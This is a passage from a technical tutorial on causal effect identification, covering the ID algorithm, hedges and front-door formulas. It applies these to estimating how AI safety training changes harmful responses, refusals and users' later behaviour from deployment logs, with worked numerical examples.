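The raw difference between versions is 45 percentage points. To apply the formula, the analyst averages each of the middle columns over the versions, which have equal shares of traffic. This gives complaint rates of 35% without a warning and 65% with one. The new version's rate under do(T = 1) is then 0.25 × 35% + 0.75 × 65% = 57.5%, and the old version's under do(T = 0) is 0.75 × 35% + 0.25 × 65% = 42.5%. The difference of 15 points, which the analyst found without knowing who was irritable, is the true effect, since the new version adds 50 points to the share of warnings and each warning adds 30 points to the chance of a complaint.

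The result depends on the absence of two edges, T → Y and T ↔ M. If users also reacted to the version's name, the graph would need T → Y. The term for Y would then become P(y | do(t, m)), and after fixing M the algorithm could not fix T, because T would still have Y as a child in its own district. If an unrecorded trait of the user influenced both the warnings and the choice of version, the graph would need T ↔ M. T would then have M as a child in its own district, so the term for M would not be identified.

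Recorded background variables cause no such trouble. Shpitser derives the formula with an extra covariate C that precedes the other variables:

P(y | do(t)) = Σ_c P(c) Σₘ P(m | t, c) Σₜ′ P(y | t′, m, c) P(t′ | c).

It applies the front-door formula within each value of C and averages the results.

### Why the bow arc fails

If the log in the warning example did not record M, the graph would shrink to the bow arc, T → Y with T ↔ Y. The algorithm keeps only Y, so it has to fix T, but it can't because Y is both a child of T and a member of T's district. There is nothing else to fix, so the algorithm reports failure.

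The method fails here because the effect is not identified. We can prove this with two models that have the same graph and recorded distribution but different effects. Let U be a hidden fair coin, and let T = U in both models.

- In model A, Y equals T, except that chance flips it with probability 0.1.
- In model B, Y equals U, except that chance flips it with probability 0.1.

As long as nobody intervenes, T and U are the same number, so both models generate the same data:

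| Recorded distribution | Y = 0 | Y = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| T = 0 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| T = 1 | 0.05 | 0.45 |

An intervention that sets T to 1 separates T from U. In model A, Y follows T, so P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) = 0.9. In model B, Y still follows the coin, so the probability is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5. No calculation on the recorded data can give both answers. Without the random flips, two cells of the table would be zero, and one could blame the failure on a lack of overlap.

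The effect is unidentified even in models that use both the hidden path into Y, which model A leaves unused, and the arrow from T to Y, which model B leaves unused. Let Y copy T with probability λ and copy U otherwise, again with a 10% chance of a flip. The recorded distribution is the same for every λ, but P(Y = 1 | do(T = 1)) equals 0.5 + 0.4λ. Any λ strictly between 0 and 1 uses both edges, so the effect can still lie anywhere between 0.5 and 0.9.

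*What Should We Measure Next?* (Väänänen, Cui and colleagues, 2026) uses the bow arc to show how new measurements can help identify an effect. Recording the common causes of T and Y makes adjustment possible, and recording an unconfounded mediator between T and Y gives the front-door graph.

### Hedges

In larger graphs, the structure that stops the algorithm may have more than two variables. Suppose the algorithm needs the term for a district D. A hedge is a set H of recorded variables that contains D and at least one other variable and meets two conditions:

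- Two-headed arrows connect all members of H without leaving H.
- Every member of H has a directed path to D without leaving H.

Akbari, Jamshidi and colleagues (2022) use this compact definition in *Causal Effect Identification in Uncertain Causal Networks*, having earlier proved it equivalent to the standard one from Shpitser and Pearl (2006). The standard definition describes two sets of variables, one inside the other. Two-headed arrows connect the variables within each set, and only the larger set contains a treatment. Every variable in either set has a directed path, within that set, to a shared group of variables called the roots. The roots have directed paths to the outcome that don't pass through a treatment.

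A hedge blocks the algorithm because, to isolate D, the algorithm would have to fix every other member of H. When it tries to fix the first one, all the edges inside H are still in place, so that variable has a directed path to some member of D, and two-headed arrows connect it to the same member. The variable therefore has a descendant in its own district and is not fixable. Conversely, as Shpitser explains, when the algorithm gets stuck, D and the variables it could not fix form a hedge.

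At least one variable in H but outside D must be a treatment. If H contained no treatment, step 1 would have kept all its members, because each has a path to D and D leads to the outcome. Step 2 would then have placed them all in D.

In the bow arc, D is {Y} and H is {T, Y}. Other hedges are harder to spot:

| Graph | D | H | Effect of T on Y |
|---|---|---|---|
| T → Y, T ↔ Y | {Y} | {T, Y} | Not identified |
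| T → M → Y, T ↔ M | {M} | {T, M} | Not identified |
| T → Y, T ↔ C ↔ Y | {Y} | None | Identified |
| T → Y, T ↔ C ↔ Y, C → Y | {C, Y} | {T, C, Y} | Not identified |

In the second graph, nothing confounds T and Y directly, and the hedge does not include Y. The last two graphs differ by a single arrow. If having complained last year makes customers give lower ratings, for example because the complaint went badly, the analyst has to add C → Y to the graph of the earlier example. The algorithm must then keep past complaints instead of summing them out, and as a result it cannot remove T.

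For a single treatment T, the analyst can quickly check a criterion from Tian and Pearl by eye. The analyst looks only at Y and the variables with a directed path to Y. The effect is identified if no chain of two-headed arrows among these variables connects T to one of its children. The front-door graph meets the criterion because T's only child is M and no two-headed arrow touches M.

A graph that fails this check may still have an identifiable effect. Take W → Z → T → Y with T ↔ W ↔ Y. The chain through W connects T to its child Y, yet the algorithm succeeds. It fixes Z, which is alone in its district, then W, which has lost its only child, and then T. The result is

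P(y | do(t)) = Σ_w P(t, y | w, z) P(w) / Σ_w P(t | w, z) P(w).

The right-hand side must be the same for every value z, a constraint that can serve as a test of the graph.

### Soundness, completeness and a corrected theorem

The ID algorithm is sound, meaning that any formula it returns equals the effect in every causal model with the given graph. It is also complete, meaning that it fails only when the effect is not identified. The coin models prove this for the bow arc, and Shpitser and Pearl proved in 2006 that every hedge permits a similar pair of models. So if the algorithm fails on a query, the analyst has no reason to look for another formula based on the same graph and data.

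The 2006 paper also contained a mistaken corollary, which Shpitser corrected in 2023 after Ema Perković showed him a counterexample. The corollary stated that the effect of intervening on several variables at once is identified if and only if no hedge exists for any effect of some of the treatments on some of the outcomes.

The counterexample has four variables, with the edges W → A₁ → Y, A₂ → Y and A₂ ↔ W ↔ Y. The first case is an intervention on A₂ alone. The algorithm keeps W, A₁ and Y, because W influences Y through A₁. W and Y form one district, and the algorithm must fix A₂ to isolate it. It cannot do so, because Y is a child of A₂ and in the same district as A₂. The sets {W, Y} and {A₂, W, Y} therefore form a hedge, and P(y | do(a₂)) is not identified.

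Now let the intervention set A₁ as well. W can no longer influence Y, so the algorithm keeps only Y. It fixes A₁, then W, then A₂, and obtains

P(y | do(a₁, a₂)) = Σ_w P(y, a₂ | a₁, w) P(w) / Σ_w P(a₂ | a₁, w) P(w).

The joint effect is identified even though the effect of A₂ alone is not, which contradicts the corollary. The corrected criterion depends only on whether there is a hedge for the effect in question, not on effects with fewer treatments or outcomes.

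The mistake did not affect the algorithm or its proof of completeness. The only possible error under the old criterion was to reject an identified effect, because any hedge for the full effect also counted under the old wording. The two criteria are equivalent when there is one treatment and one outcome, but the difference can matter when an analyst studies interventions at several points in a conversation.

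Computer-checked proofs offer some protection against errors of this kind. *CausalSmith* (2026) describes Causalean, a library that formalises most classical results of causal inference in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step of a proof. Lean would reject a proof of the faulty corollary, but it cannot check whether a formal statement expresses what its author meant.

The ID algorithm is complete relative to what the graph encodes, but an analyst may know more than that. Shpitser and colleagues give an example based on studies of river blindness, in which M and Y form a bow arc and a third variable, A, takes the values 0 and 1. The hidden variable affects only M when A = 0 and only Y when A = 1. Because it doesn't confound M and Y within either group, P(y | a, m) is the correct effect of setting A and M. But an ordinary graph has to include every edge present in either group,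 so it shows the hidden variable affecting both M and Y, and the ID algorithm fails.

An analyst who is unsure whether an edge belongs in the graph can include it. Akbari and colleagues prove that a formula valid for one graph stays valid after any edges are removed, so if the algorithm still succeeds with the uncertain edge included, the formula is correct whether or not that edge exists. If the analyst leaves out an edge that does exist, the formula may be wrong.

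If the effect is not identified in the full graph, the analyst may want to know which doubtful edges to remove. Akbari and colleagues assign a probability to each edge and look for the most plausible graph in which the effect is identified. This problem is NP-complete, so there is probably no fast general method, although checking any single graph is easy. In one of their examples, the doubtful edges have probabilities of 0.7, 0.7 and 0.9. One formula requires the 0.9 edge to be absent and is valid with probability 0.10. Another requires both 0.7 edges to be absent and is valid with probability 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.09. The first formula is therefore safer, even though the most probable graph in which the effect is identified supports the second.

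### Effects within subgroups

Many questions concern an effect among people or cases with a particular characteristic z, written P(y | do(t), z). Shpitser and Pearl extended the algorithm to these effects and proved the extension complete in *Identification of Conditional Interventional Distributions* (2012, first presented in 2006).

The effect within a subgroup, P(y | do(t), z), can be identified even when the joint distribution P(y, z | do(t)) is not, so trying to identify the joint distribution and divide it by P(z | do(t)) sometimes fails unnecessarily. In the graph T → Z → Y with T → Y and T ↔ Z, the joint distribution is not identified because T and Z form a bow arc. But nothing confounds Z and Y once an intervention has set T, so observing Z = z has the same consequences for Y as setting it. The subgroup effect therefore equals P(y | do(t, z)), which the ID algorithm reduces to P(y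 | t, z). Before it computes a joint distribution, the extended algorithm replaces observing a variable with setting it wherever the do-calculus permits.

In the complaints example, by contrast, the overall effect of the version on ratings is identified, but the effect among customers who complained last year is not. The hidden temper that links complaints and ratings rules out an exchange, and to identify the joint distribution of C and Y, the algorithm would have to fix T while T, C and Y still form one district.

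### Software

Tikka and Karvanen's R package causaleffect runs the complete algorithm automatically and returns either a formula or the part of the graph that blocks identification. Väänänen and colleagues point out that, when identification fails, the package returns a pair of graphs containing a hedge, and that the hedge itself may have fewer edges than those graphs. A Python library of the same name also implements the algorithm. DAGitty, a popular tool for drawing causal graphs, finds sets of variables for adjustment, but Tikka and Karvanen noted in 2017 that it had no complete criterion for identification. If DAGitty finds no adjustment set, the effect may still be identifiable through a front-door formula.

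The formulas that such programs return can be longer than necessary. Lodato and colleagues explain that the 2006 version writes out every sum or ratio its steps require, even if the terms would cancel. Two programs, or one program run with two valid orders of the variables, may therefore return expressions that look different but have the same value whenever the graph is correct.

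## Which effects of safety training the logs can yield

Four graphs cover most of the questions a company might try to answer with a deployment log. They differ in what the log records and in whether the analyst wants to know about the model's response, the user's later behaviour or a later turn of the conversation.

| Graph | Arrows | Two-headed arrows | Districts | Effect of T |
|---|---|---|---|---|
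| One turn, full context | T → M, X → M | T ↔ X | {T, X}, {M} | On M: identified |
| One turn, context missing | T → M | T ↔ M | {T, M} | On M: not identified |
| Downstream outcome | T → M, X → M, X → Y, M → Y | T ↔ X, T ↔ Y, X ↔ Y | {T, X, Y}, {M} | On Y: identified |
| Two turns | T → M₁, X₁ → M₁, X₁ → X₂, M₁ → X₂, T → M₂, X₂ → M₂ | T ↔ X₁, T ↔ X₂, X₁ ↔ X₂ | {T, X₁, X₂}, {M₁}, {M₂} | On M₂: identified |

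These conclusions follow from Tian and Pearl's exact test, which requires that T not share a district with any of its children. Only the graph with the missing context violates this condition, which *Semiparametric Inference For Causal Effects In Graphical Models With Hidden Variables* (2020) named primal fixability.

Tian and Pearl also give a formula for every graph that meets the condition. In practice, it amounts to four steps:

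1. List the variables so that causes come before effects, and write the recorded distribution as a product with one factor per variable, each conditional on everything earlier in the list.
2. In the factors for variables outside T's district, set the treatment to t.
3. Multiply the factors for T's district, including T's own, and sum the product over all values t′ of the treatment.
4. Multiply the two results and sum out the variables that are not of interest.

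In a deployment log, the choice of version, the users' messages and their later behaviour all depend on the hidden user state, so they lie in T's district. The responses lie outside it because the model receives nothing from the user except the context. The analyst therefore takes the model's behaviour from version t alone and averages the users' behaviour over both versions. This fails if hidden causes of the version also affect the response other than through the recorded context, or if the version influences users other than through the recorded responses.

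### One turn with the full context

Suppose the log records everything the model received and the analyst wants the effect of the version on the response. The algorithm keeps X and M. No two-headed arrow joins them, so the effect splits into a term for the context and a term for the response.

| Term | Fix | Why the algorithm may fix it | Resulting distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context, {X} | M | M has no children | P(t, x) |
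| | T | Fixing M deleted T → M, so T has no children | P(x) |
| Response, {M} | X | The only descendant of X is M, which is in another district | P(t) P(m \| t, x) |
| | T | Fixing X deleted T ↔ X, so T is alone in its district | P(m \| t, x) |

The result is the adjustment formula with the context in place of the hidden user state:

P(m | do(t)) = Σₓ P(m | t, x) P(x).

Here P(x) is the distribution of contexts in the whole log, with the traffic of both versions pooled.

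The example that opened the discussion of confounding had benign and adversarial users, and the analyst couldn't tell them apart. Suppose the two groups differ only in what they ask. All requests from adversarial users are risky, and so are 1% of requests from benign users. The old version responds harmfully to 10% of risky requests and the new version to 5%, and neither responds harmfully to ordinary requests. These figures reproduce all the rates in that example.

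| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Risky share of the version's own traffic | 2.98% | 10.90% |
| Harmful responses to risky requests | 10% | 5% |
| Raw harmful-response rate | 0.298% | 0.545% |
| Rate with the pooled risky share, 6.94% | 0.694% | 0.347% |

The last row matches the true rates under do(T = 0) and do(T = 1). The analyst found these rates by reading the requests, without learning anything about who sent them.

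The derivation doesn't depend on how users got one version or the other. A free-trial campaign, a price tier, a country and a personal preference all appear in the graph as T ↔ X. If a router also chooses the version after reading the request, the graph gains the arrow X → T. T is then a descendant of X in the same district, so the algorithm must fix T before X, but the resulting formula is the same. The formula requires each version to receive some requests of every kind, which a strict router may prevent.

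An arrow in the other direction, T → X, matters more. It belongs in the graph if users write differently when they know which version they have. Together with T ↔ X it forms a bow arc, and the total effect on the response is no longer identified, because we cannot tell from the log how much of the difference in requests comes from a version attracting different users and how much comes from users changing what they write. The formula still gives the direct effect for the pooled contexts. An analyst who is unsure whether users adapted should report the result as a direct effect, which is correct in both cases.

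If versions were assigned at random and users then adapted to them, the graph would have T → X but not T ↔ X. Comparing the raw rates P(m | t) across versions would then give the total effect, and adjusting for context would remove the part of it that comes from users changing their requests.

A company can also identify the effect of the training in each context x from the log, because P(m | do(t), x) equals P(m | t, x) by Shpitser and Pearl's method for subgroup effects. If M records refusals, the company can check whether the training increased refusals of dangerous requests, harmless ones, or both.

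### One turn with the context missing or reduced to a topic

If the company deletes the prompts, the graph shrinks to the bow arc T → M with T ↔ M. The effect on the response is then not identified, because the three earlier models fit the same log of versions and responses but give different effects.

Companies that delete prompts often keep a topic label C, such as "chemistry" or "homework help". A classifier computes C from the prompt, so the hidden prompt is a common cause of C and the response. The model receives the prompt but not the label, so the graph has no arrow C → M. It has T → M with T ↔ M, T ↔ C and C ↔ M, and all three variables form one district. To find the effect on M, the algorithm sums out C, which leaves the bow arc, so the effect is not identified. The effect within a single topic is not identified either, for the same reason as the effect among customers who complained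 last year.

Suppose "chemistry" covers a fifth of each version's traffic, including all the risky requests from the previous example. Within chemistry, the harmful-response rate is 1.49% for the old version and 2.73% for the new one. For other topics, both rates are zero. Averaging over topics gives 0.298% and 0.545%, the same as the raw rates. Adjusting for topic removes none of the confounding, because within chemistry the new version still receives far more of the risky requests.

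A label L would be good enough under either of two conditions:

- It captures everything in the context that affects the response, so that P(m | t, x) = P(m | t, l). In the example, a label that separates risky from ordinary requests would do this.
- It captures every difference between the contexts that the two versions receive, so that P(x | t, l) = P(x | l). For example, a company might give the new version to 80% of its coding customers and 20% of its other customers, choosing at random within each group. The product would then be a sufficient label, even though it says little about what anyone asked.

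Under either condition, the analyst can use L in place of X in the adjustment formula. Ordinary topic labels are unlikely to meet either condition. An analyst who has only the labels cannot test whether they do, but a company that keeps the full text of a small random sample of conversations can test both conditions on that sample.

### What happens after the response

A safety team may care less about the response than about its consequences, such as whether a user goes on to cause harm. Hidden traits now affect the choice of version, the context and the outcome, which gives two-headed arrows between all three pairs. The context may also affect the outcome directly. The recorded distribution has the factors

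P(t, x) · P(m | t, x) · P(y | t, x, m).

Only the middle factor belongs to a variable outside T's district. Setting the treatment to t there and summing the others over t′ gives

P(y | do(t)) = Σₓ Σₘ P(m | t, x) Σₜ′ P(t′, x) P(y | t′, x, m).

The ID algorithm reaches the same formula by keeping X, M and Y, which split into the districts {M} and {X, Y}. To isolate {X, Y}, it first fixes M. This removes T's only child, so it can then sum out T.

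This is Shpitser's front-door formula with a covariate. The formula stays the same even though the context shares hidden causes with both the version and the outcome. *Causal Inference and Data Fusion in Econometrics* (2019) calls the underlying condition the conditional front-door criterion and describes the method as two ordinary adjustments in a row.

Adjusting for the version, T, works because once the context and response are known, T carries information only about differences between users. By assumption, the version affects the outcome only through the response. So if users of the two versions behave differently after reading the same answer to the same request, the two groups must have already differed. Averaging over t′ restores the mix of people who send that request.

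Suppose the context is fixed as a single request for dangerous instructions, which many users send word for word. Each version of the model gives either one standard refusal or one standard compliant answer. The old version refuses 30% of the time and the new version 70%. The hidden trait U is 1 for determined users and 0 for casual ones, and Y is 1 if the user later attempts the harmful act.

| | Casual users (U = 0) | Determined users (U = 1) |
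|---|---|---|
| Share of users | 50% | 50% |
| Share who have the new version | 20% | 80% |
| Attempt harm after a refusal | 10% | 50% |
| Attempt harm after compliance | 30% | 90% |

The log contains only the version, the response and the outcome. Since 80% of the old version's users are casual, the logged rate of attempts after that version refuses is 0.8 × 10% + 0.2 × 50% = 18%. The other entries follow in the same way.

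| Attempt rate in the log | After a refusal | After compliance | All users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 18% | 42% | 34.8% |
| New version | 42% | 78% | 52.8% |
| Average of the two versions | 30% | 60% | |

The raw difference is +0.18, so the safety training appears to have raised the probability of an attempt by 18 percentage points. The front-door formula uses the averages in the last row, since each version has half of the users. Under do(T = 1), the attempt rate is 0.7 × 30% + 0.3 × 60% = 39%. Under do(T = 0), it is 0.3 × 30% + 0.7 × 60% = 51%. The difference is −0.12, which is the true effect. The formula recovers this effect even though a refusal lowers the attempt rate by 40 points among determined users and by 20 among casual ones.

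Jin and Syrgkanis warn that a model that learns from the log how outcomes depend on the context and the response, but ignores the version, inherits the bias in who chose which version. In this example, most refusals come from the new version and therefore go to determined users. Of all users who received a refusal, 34.8% attempted harm, as did 52.8% of those who received an answer. Using these rates for both versions gives an effect of −7.2 points, which has the right sign but is much too small.

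They also write that identification is impossible without a randomised experiment, however large the log. That is too strong for the graph they draw, which has the structure used here. With enough overlap, averaging over versions recovers the expected outcome for a given context and response from the log alone, and this is the quantity they want the experiment to supply. But in practice the responses they consider are whole summaries and code patches. Two models rarely write the same text for the same prompt, so the log usually has no outcomes for one of the versions in the inner sum.

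### When the version affects the outcome directly

The front-door result depends on the graph having no arrow T → Y. Suppose instead that all users are alike, chance decides who gets which version, and something about the new version other than its answers provokes users. Let the attempt rates after each response match the log, at 18% and 42% for the old version and 42% and 78% for the new one. This model produces the same log, but its true effect is +0.18. If the graph contains both T → Y and T ↔ Y, we therefore cannot tell from the log whether training prevented or caused harm.

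Product features other than handover notices can also create this arrow. For example, a slower version may make users impatient. If the log records response times, the analyst can treat them as part of the response, but there is no similar remedy for annoyance at a name or a notice that every user of one version sees.

Automated graders can also create the arrow if Y is a rating and the grader sees which model wrote the response. *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025) had ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude judge one another's outputs with no model name, the true name or a false name attached. Informativeness ratings rose by 8 to 10 percentage points when an output falsely carried the judge's own name. Hiding the version from the grader fixes this. It also matters in the one-turn graph, where the effect of the version on the grader's label is still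 identified but includes any prejudice the grader has.

Replacing the response text with a label also creates the arrow T → Y. An analyst might record only "refused" or "complied" so that both versions produce the same values of M. But users react to the text, so if the new version's refusals are politer or its answers vaguer, the version affects the outcome in ways the label doesn't capture. The graph then has both T → Y and T ↔ Y, and the effect on the outcome is not identified. The worked example avoids this problem only because it assumes that all refusals are identical and all answers are identical.

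The formula needs the full context for the same reason as in the one-turn graph. Without X, the graph gains T ↔ M and M ↔ Y. The algorithm then has to isolate the district {M, Y}, but T is in the same district as its child M, so {T, M, Y} is a hedge. An analyst without X therefore cannot identify the effect on the response or on its consequences.

### Two turns

Safety training may also change how a conversation develops. In the two-turn graph, X₁ is the context of the first response, M₁. X₂ is the context of the second response and contains X₁, M₁ and the user's new message. The same version answers both turns, and the hidden user state affects T, X₁ and X₂.

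Each turn has its own context, so the analyst does not need the single-round restriction that Jin and Syrgkanis impose. For example, the user's persistence affects M₂ only through what the user writes, which is included in X₂.

To find the effect on M₂, the algorithm keeps X₁, M₁, X₂ and M₂. They form the districts {M₁}, {M₂} and {X₁, X₂}. The terms for the responses are P(m₁ | t, x₁) and P(m₂ | t, x₂). For the remaining district, the algorithm fixes M₂ and M₁, which removes both of T's children, and then sums out T. The result is

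P(m₂ | do(t)) = Σ P(m₁ | t, x₁) P(m₂ | t, x₂) Σₜ′ P(t′, x₁) P(x₂ | t′, x₁, m₁),

where the outer sum runs over x₁, m₁ and x₂. Guo and Nabi (2024), in *Average Causal Effect Estimation in DAGs with Hidden Variables*, obtain a formula of the same form for one of their example graphs. In effect, the analyst applies the front-door method to the user's second message and then asks how version t would answer it.

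Suppose the users in the previous example can try again. After a refusal, 20% of casual users and 80% of determined users disguise the request and resend it. Nobody does this after the model complies. The old version of the model gives a harmful answer to 30% of disguised requests, and the new version to 24%.

| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| First response is a refusal | 30% | 70% |
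| Users who retry after a refusal, in the log | 32% | 68% |
| The same, averaged over versions | 50% | 50% |
| Harmful answers to disguised requests | 30% | 24% |
| Harmful second responses, raw | 2.9% | 11.4% |
| Harmful second responses under do(T) | 4.5% | 8.4% |

The raw comparison shows a rise of 8.5 percentage points in the rate of harmful second responses, more than twice the true rise of 3.9. The new version is safer for every request, but the rate still rises because it refuses more often and so receives more disguised requests. Looking at the second response alone would therefore be misleading. The joint distribution of both responses is also identified, so the analyst can compute the share of conversations with at least one harmful response, which falls from 74.5% under do(T = 0) to 38.4% under do(T = 1).

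Some users leave after the first response, and the version influences who stays. The analyst should therefore count "no further message" as a possible value of X₂ instead of dropping those conversations.

In longer conversations, the sum over t′ has to cover all of the user's messages together. For three turns, it is Σₜ′ P(t′, x₁) P(x₂ | t′, x₁, m₁) P(x₃ | t′, x₂, m₂). Averaging over versions separately at each turn would be wrong because it would leave out the information about the user in earlier messages.

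The version may also change within a conversation, as it can when OpenAI routes each message separately. The two turns then have separate treatments, T₁ and T₂. If the log records both, the same formula gives the effect of setting them to t₁ and t₂, with t₁ in the factor for M₁ and t₂ in the factor for M₂.

### The blinding condition

The two-turn formula requires that the version affect the user's second message only through the first response. This holds if users cannot tell which version they have. Medical researchers meet a similar condition by blinding, which means hiding from patients which drug they are taking. If a label on the screen names the version, the graph gains the arrow T → X₂ alongside T ↔ X₂. T then has a child in its own district, and the effect on the second response is not identified. In the example, the same log could also come from identical users who retry more often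 because they see the new version's name, in which case the true rise would be 8.5 points.

Blinding allows users to respond to anything they notice in the logged text, so the versions need not seem alike. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* describe a March 2026 update to GPT-5.3 Instant that reduced teaser phrases such as "If you want…". Removing an offer of further help may well change what users write next, but that effect passes through M₁, where the formula accounts for it. In the experiment by Jahani and colleagues, participants did not know that a hidden step might rewrite their prompts, so they could adjust to the rewriting only by responding to the images they received.

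The update kept the name GPT-5.3 Instant, so users could not tell from the displayed name that the model had changed. But OpenAI announced the change publicly, and users who read the announcement may have changed their prompts in response. Users can also ask ChatGPT which model is active, and OpenAI's head of ChatGPT said in a statement about routing, which Willison reproduces, that it will tell them. That answer is part of a logged response, so it doesn't add the arrow T → X₂. However, a response that truthfully names the new version never comes from the old one, so the inner sum has no data for that case.

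Knowing that the model has changed may have little effect on how people use some products. *What Lies Beneath?* (2023) tested two models behind a tool in which people compared search results to find matches. Participants couldn't reliably tell the models apart. Those who believed that the model had switched made about as many comparisons and spent about as much time as the others, though they scrolled through two more results on average. The newer model did make people take longer over positive or uncertain matches. The two-turn graph assumes this pattern, but one experiment with a search tool is weak evidence about people trying to get past a refusal.

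Blinding is hardest to defend when users choose the version themselves, because they know what they chose. It is more plausible when the company moves customers to a new version by region or subscription tier without telling them. These groups can still differ in unrecorded ways, so the two-headed arrows remain, but the users have no version label to react to. Someone who has used the same version for weeks may still have learned its habits in earlier conversations, which opens a route from T to both X₁ and X₂ that bypasses M₁. The analyst can close this route by using only each user's first conversation with the assigned version.

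If users do know their version, the log still identifies P(m₂ | do(t), x₂), which equals P(m₂ | t, x₂). The analyst can compare how the two versions respond to the same second-turn context, but not how often each version would lead users to create that context.

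## Checking overlap, testing the graph and computing the estimate

In the worked examples so far, every probability was known. An analyst with a real log has to estimate those probabilities, and should first check that the log contains the cases a formula uses and that the data are consistent with the graph.

### Overlap depends on the formula

*Constrained Identifiability of Causal Effects* (2024) states that a positive probability for every combination of recorded values is enough for the ID algorithm. In practice, the analyst needs positive probability only for the combinations that appear in the chosen formula.

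| Formula | What the log must contain |
|---|---|
| Adjustment for context | Each kind of request, answered by both versions |
| Adjustment for context and date | Each kind of request, answered by both versions on each date |
| Front-door with context | Each response to a request, from both versions |
| Two turns | Each first response to an opening request, from both versions, and each resulting second context, answered by the version of interest |

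If all traffic switches to the new version overnight, no date has both versions. This is not a problem for the first formula if the log holds the full context, because the date can then affect the response only through that context. But if the log omits something that changes over time, such as search results, the analyst has to adjust for the date, which is impossible when no date has both versions. Suppose the harmful-response rate was 0.60%, 0.55% and 0.50% in the last three weeks of the old version, and 0.40% in the first week of the new one. If the rate would have kept falling at the same pace without the switch, the new version lowered it by 0.05 percentage points. If the rate would have stayed at 0.50%, the new version lowered it by 0.10 points. Choosing between these figures requires an assumption about the trend.

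Outcomes such as ratings and clicks also change over time. Loghmani (2025), in *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data*, found that answers posted on a Stack Exchange forum on Mondays scored significantly higher than those posted on Fridays, and that questions followed a similar weekly pattern. On the news site Upworthy, average click rates varied by month, and the monthly averages of separate sets of headlines had correlations of 96% to 97%. In a before-and-after comparison of ratings, such swings would look like effects of the new version. The front-door formula can handle them because it allows for hidden causes of both version and outcome, and the date is one such cause.

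Contexts can also reveal the version. If the system prompt opens with the model's name, no context occurs with both versions. The analyst should then treat that line as part of T and remove it from X. In later turns, the context contains long answers that one version wrote, so the log rarely contains the other version's reply to the same context.

### Free text and coarse labels

The front-door formula compares users who read the same answer from different versions, but long answers almost never repeat. If a model gave each word of a 200-word answer a probability of one half, it would write that exact answer about once in 10⁶⁰ attempts.

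Labelling each response "refused" or "complied" restores overlap but, as explained earlier, adds the arrow T → Y. The earlier example of users who may go on to attempt harm can show how large the resulting error can be. Suppose the old version's refusals are curt, while the new version's point the user to help. A helpful refusal halves the chance of an attempt. Everything else stays the same, including the attempt rate of 60% after compliance, averaged over versions.

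| | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Refusals | 30%, all curt | 70%, all helpful |
| Attempts after a refusal, casual users | 10% | 5% |
| Attempts after a refusal, determined users | 50% | 25% |
| Attempts after a refusal, in the log | 18% | 21% |
| True attempt rate under do(T) | 51% | 28.5% |
| Front-door estimate with the coarse label | 47.9% | 31.7% |

The true effect is a fall of 22.5 percentage points, but the formula gives a fall of 16.2 because it assigns both versions the same average refusal, with an attempt rate of 19.5%. A label that separated curt from helpful refusals would not help, because the formula would then require data on how the old version's users react to helpful refusals, which they never received.

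The finer label works if each version sometimes writes each kind of refusal. A sensible procedure is therefore to start with detailed labels, merge them only as far as overlap requires, and report how much each merge changes the estimate.

*Causal Estimation for Text Data with (Apparent) Overlap Violations* (Gui and Veitch, 2022) offers a more systematic way to coarsen text. It studies the effect of a property of a text, such as whether a polite email gets a faster reply than a rude one. Adjusting for the whole text leaves no overlap, because the text determines whether the email is polite. Gui and Veitch instead train a language model to predict the outcome for a polite and for a rude version, then adjust only for these two predictions. This keeps the information relevant to the outcome and discards wording that only reveals the treatment. When they skipped the adjustment and relied on the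 outcome predictions alone, their confidence intervals almost never contained the true effect.

The counterpart for a deployment log would be a summary of each response that keeps what predicts users' reactions and drops phrases that only identify the version. But if a phrase occurs in only one version, we cannot tell from the log whether users are reacting to the phrase or whether that version has different users.

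### Testing whether the context screens off the user

The assumption that the response depends on the user only through the context has a consequence that the analyst can test. Let W be a recorded fact about the user or the occasion, such as region, account age or date. If X is the full context, then

P(m | t, x, w) = P(m | t, x).

When the same version answers identical contexts, the share of harmful responses must therefore be the same in every region, for old and new accounts, and on every date. Jailbreaks that circulate online and templates that API customers reuse provide many identical contexts. Suppose one jailbreak reaches the new version 1,000 times from each of two regions and produces 50 harmful responses in the first and 90 in the second. The difference of 4 percentage points is about 3.5 times its standard error, so chance is an unlikely explanation.

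| What still predicts the response | Likely causes |
|---|---|
| Date | Someone changed a prompt, filter or set of weights without changing the version label; the log omits search results; the grader changed |
| Region | Regional system prompts or filters; hosts that run the model with different settings |
| Account age | Memory of earlier chats; a router or filter that reads account data |
| Any of these | Some users delete certain responses more often than others do; the analyst's summary of the context treats unlike requests as alike |

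The last cause is the easiest to rule out. If region predicts the response among requests with similar summaries but not among requests with identical text, the problem is the summary, and the assumption may still hold.

Passing the test is weaker evidence than failing it. The test can reveal an unlogged input only if that input varies with region, account age or date, and a memory feature that tracks users' intentions may not vary with any of them. The test is also easy to pass with a small sample. The analyst needs about 86,000 conversations from each region to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between harmful-response rates of 0.5% and 0.6% at the 5% significance level. The analyst can also look for missing inputs by rerunning the same version on its own logged contexts.

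The choice of statistical test also depends on the type of data. Ni (2026), in *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence*, explains that contingency-table tests suit categorical variables, partial correlations suit jointly Gaussian ones, and kernel methods can handle continuous variables with nonlinear relationships. A harmful-or-not label and a repeated prompt are both categorical, so a contingency-table test suits them. If embeddings replace the repeated prompts, the analyst needs a more flexible test.

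Larger graphs may imply hundreds of independences, but most follow from a few. In one example from *Testing Causal Models with Hidden Variables in Polynomial Delay via Conditional Independencies* (2024), a graph with hidden variables implies 753 independences, and testing five of them is enough.

### The Verma constraint

The analyst cannot use ordinary independences to test the assumption that the version affects the outcome only through the response. Testing it requires another variable and a different kind of constraint, the Verma constraint, which Thomas Verma and Judea Pearl described in 1990.

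Let Z be the wave in which the company offered a user the new version. Suppose the request is fixed, so the context is constant, and the graph is Z → T → M → Y with T ↔ Y. No edge joins Z and Y, but they are dependent in the log whatever the analyst conditions on. Without conditioning, Z influences Y through T and M. Conditioning on T blocks that path but creates an association between Z and the hidden cause of T and Y, as conditioning on past complaints did in the earlier example.

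The independence appears once the algorithm fixes M. Dividing the joint distribution by P(m | t) leaves P(z) P(t | z) P(y | z, t, m) and deletes the arrow T → M. The only remaining route between Z and Y is Z → T ↔ Y, which carries no association because two arrowheads meet at T. Hence

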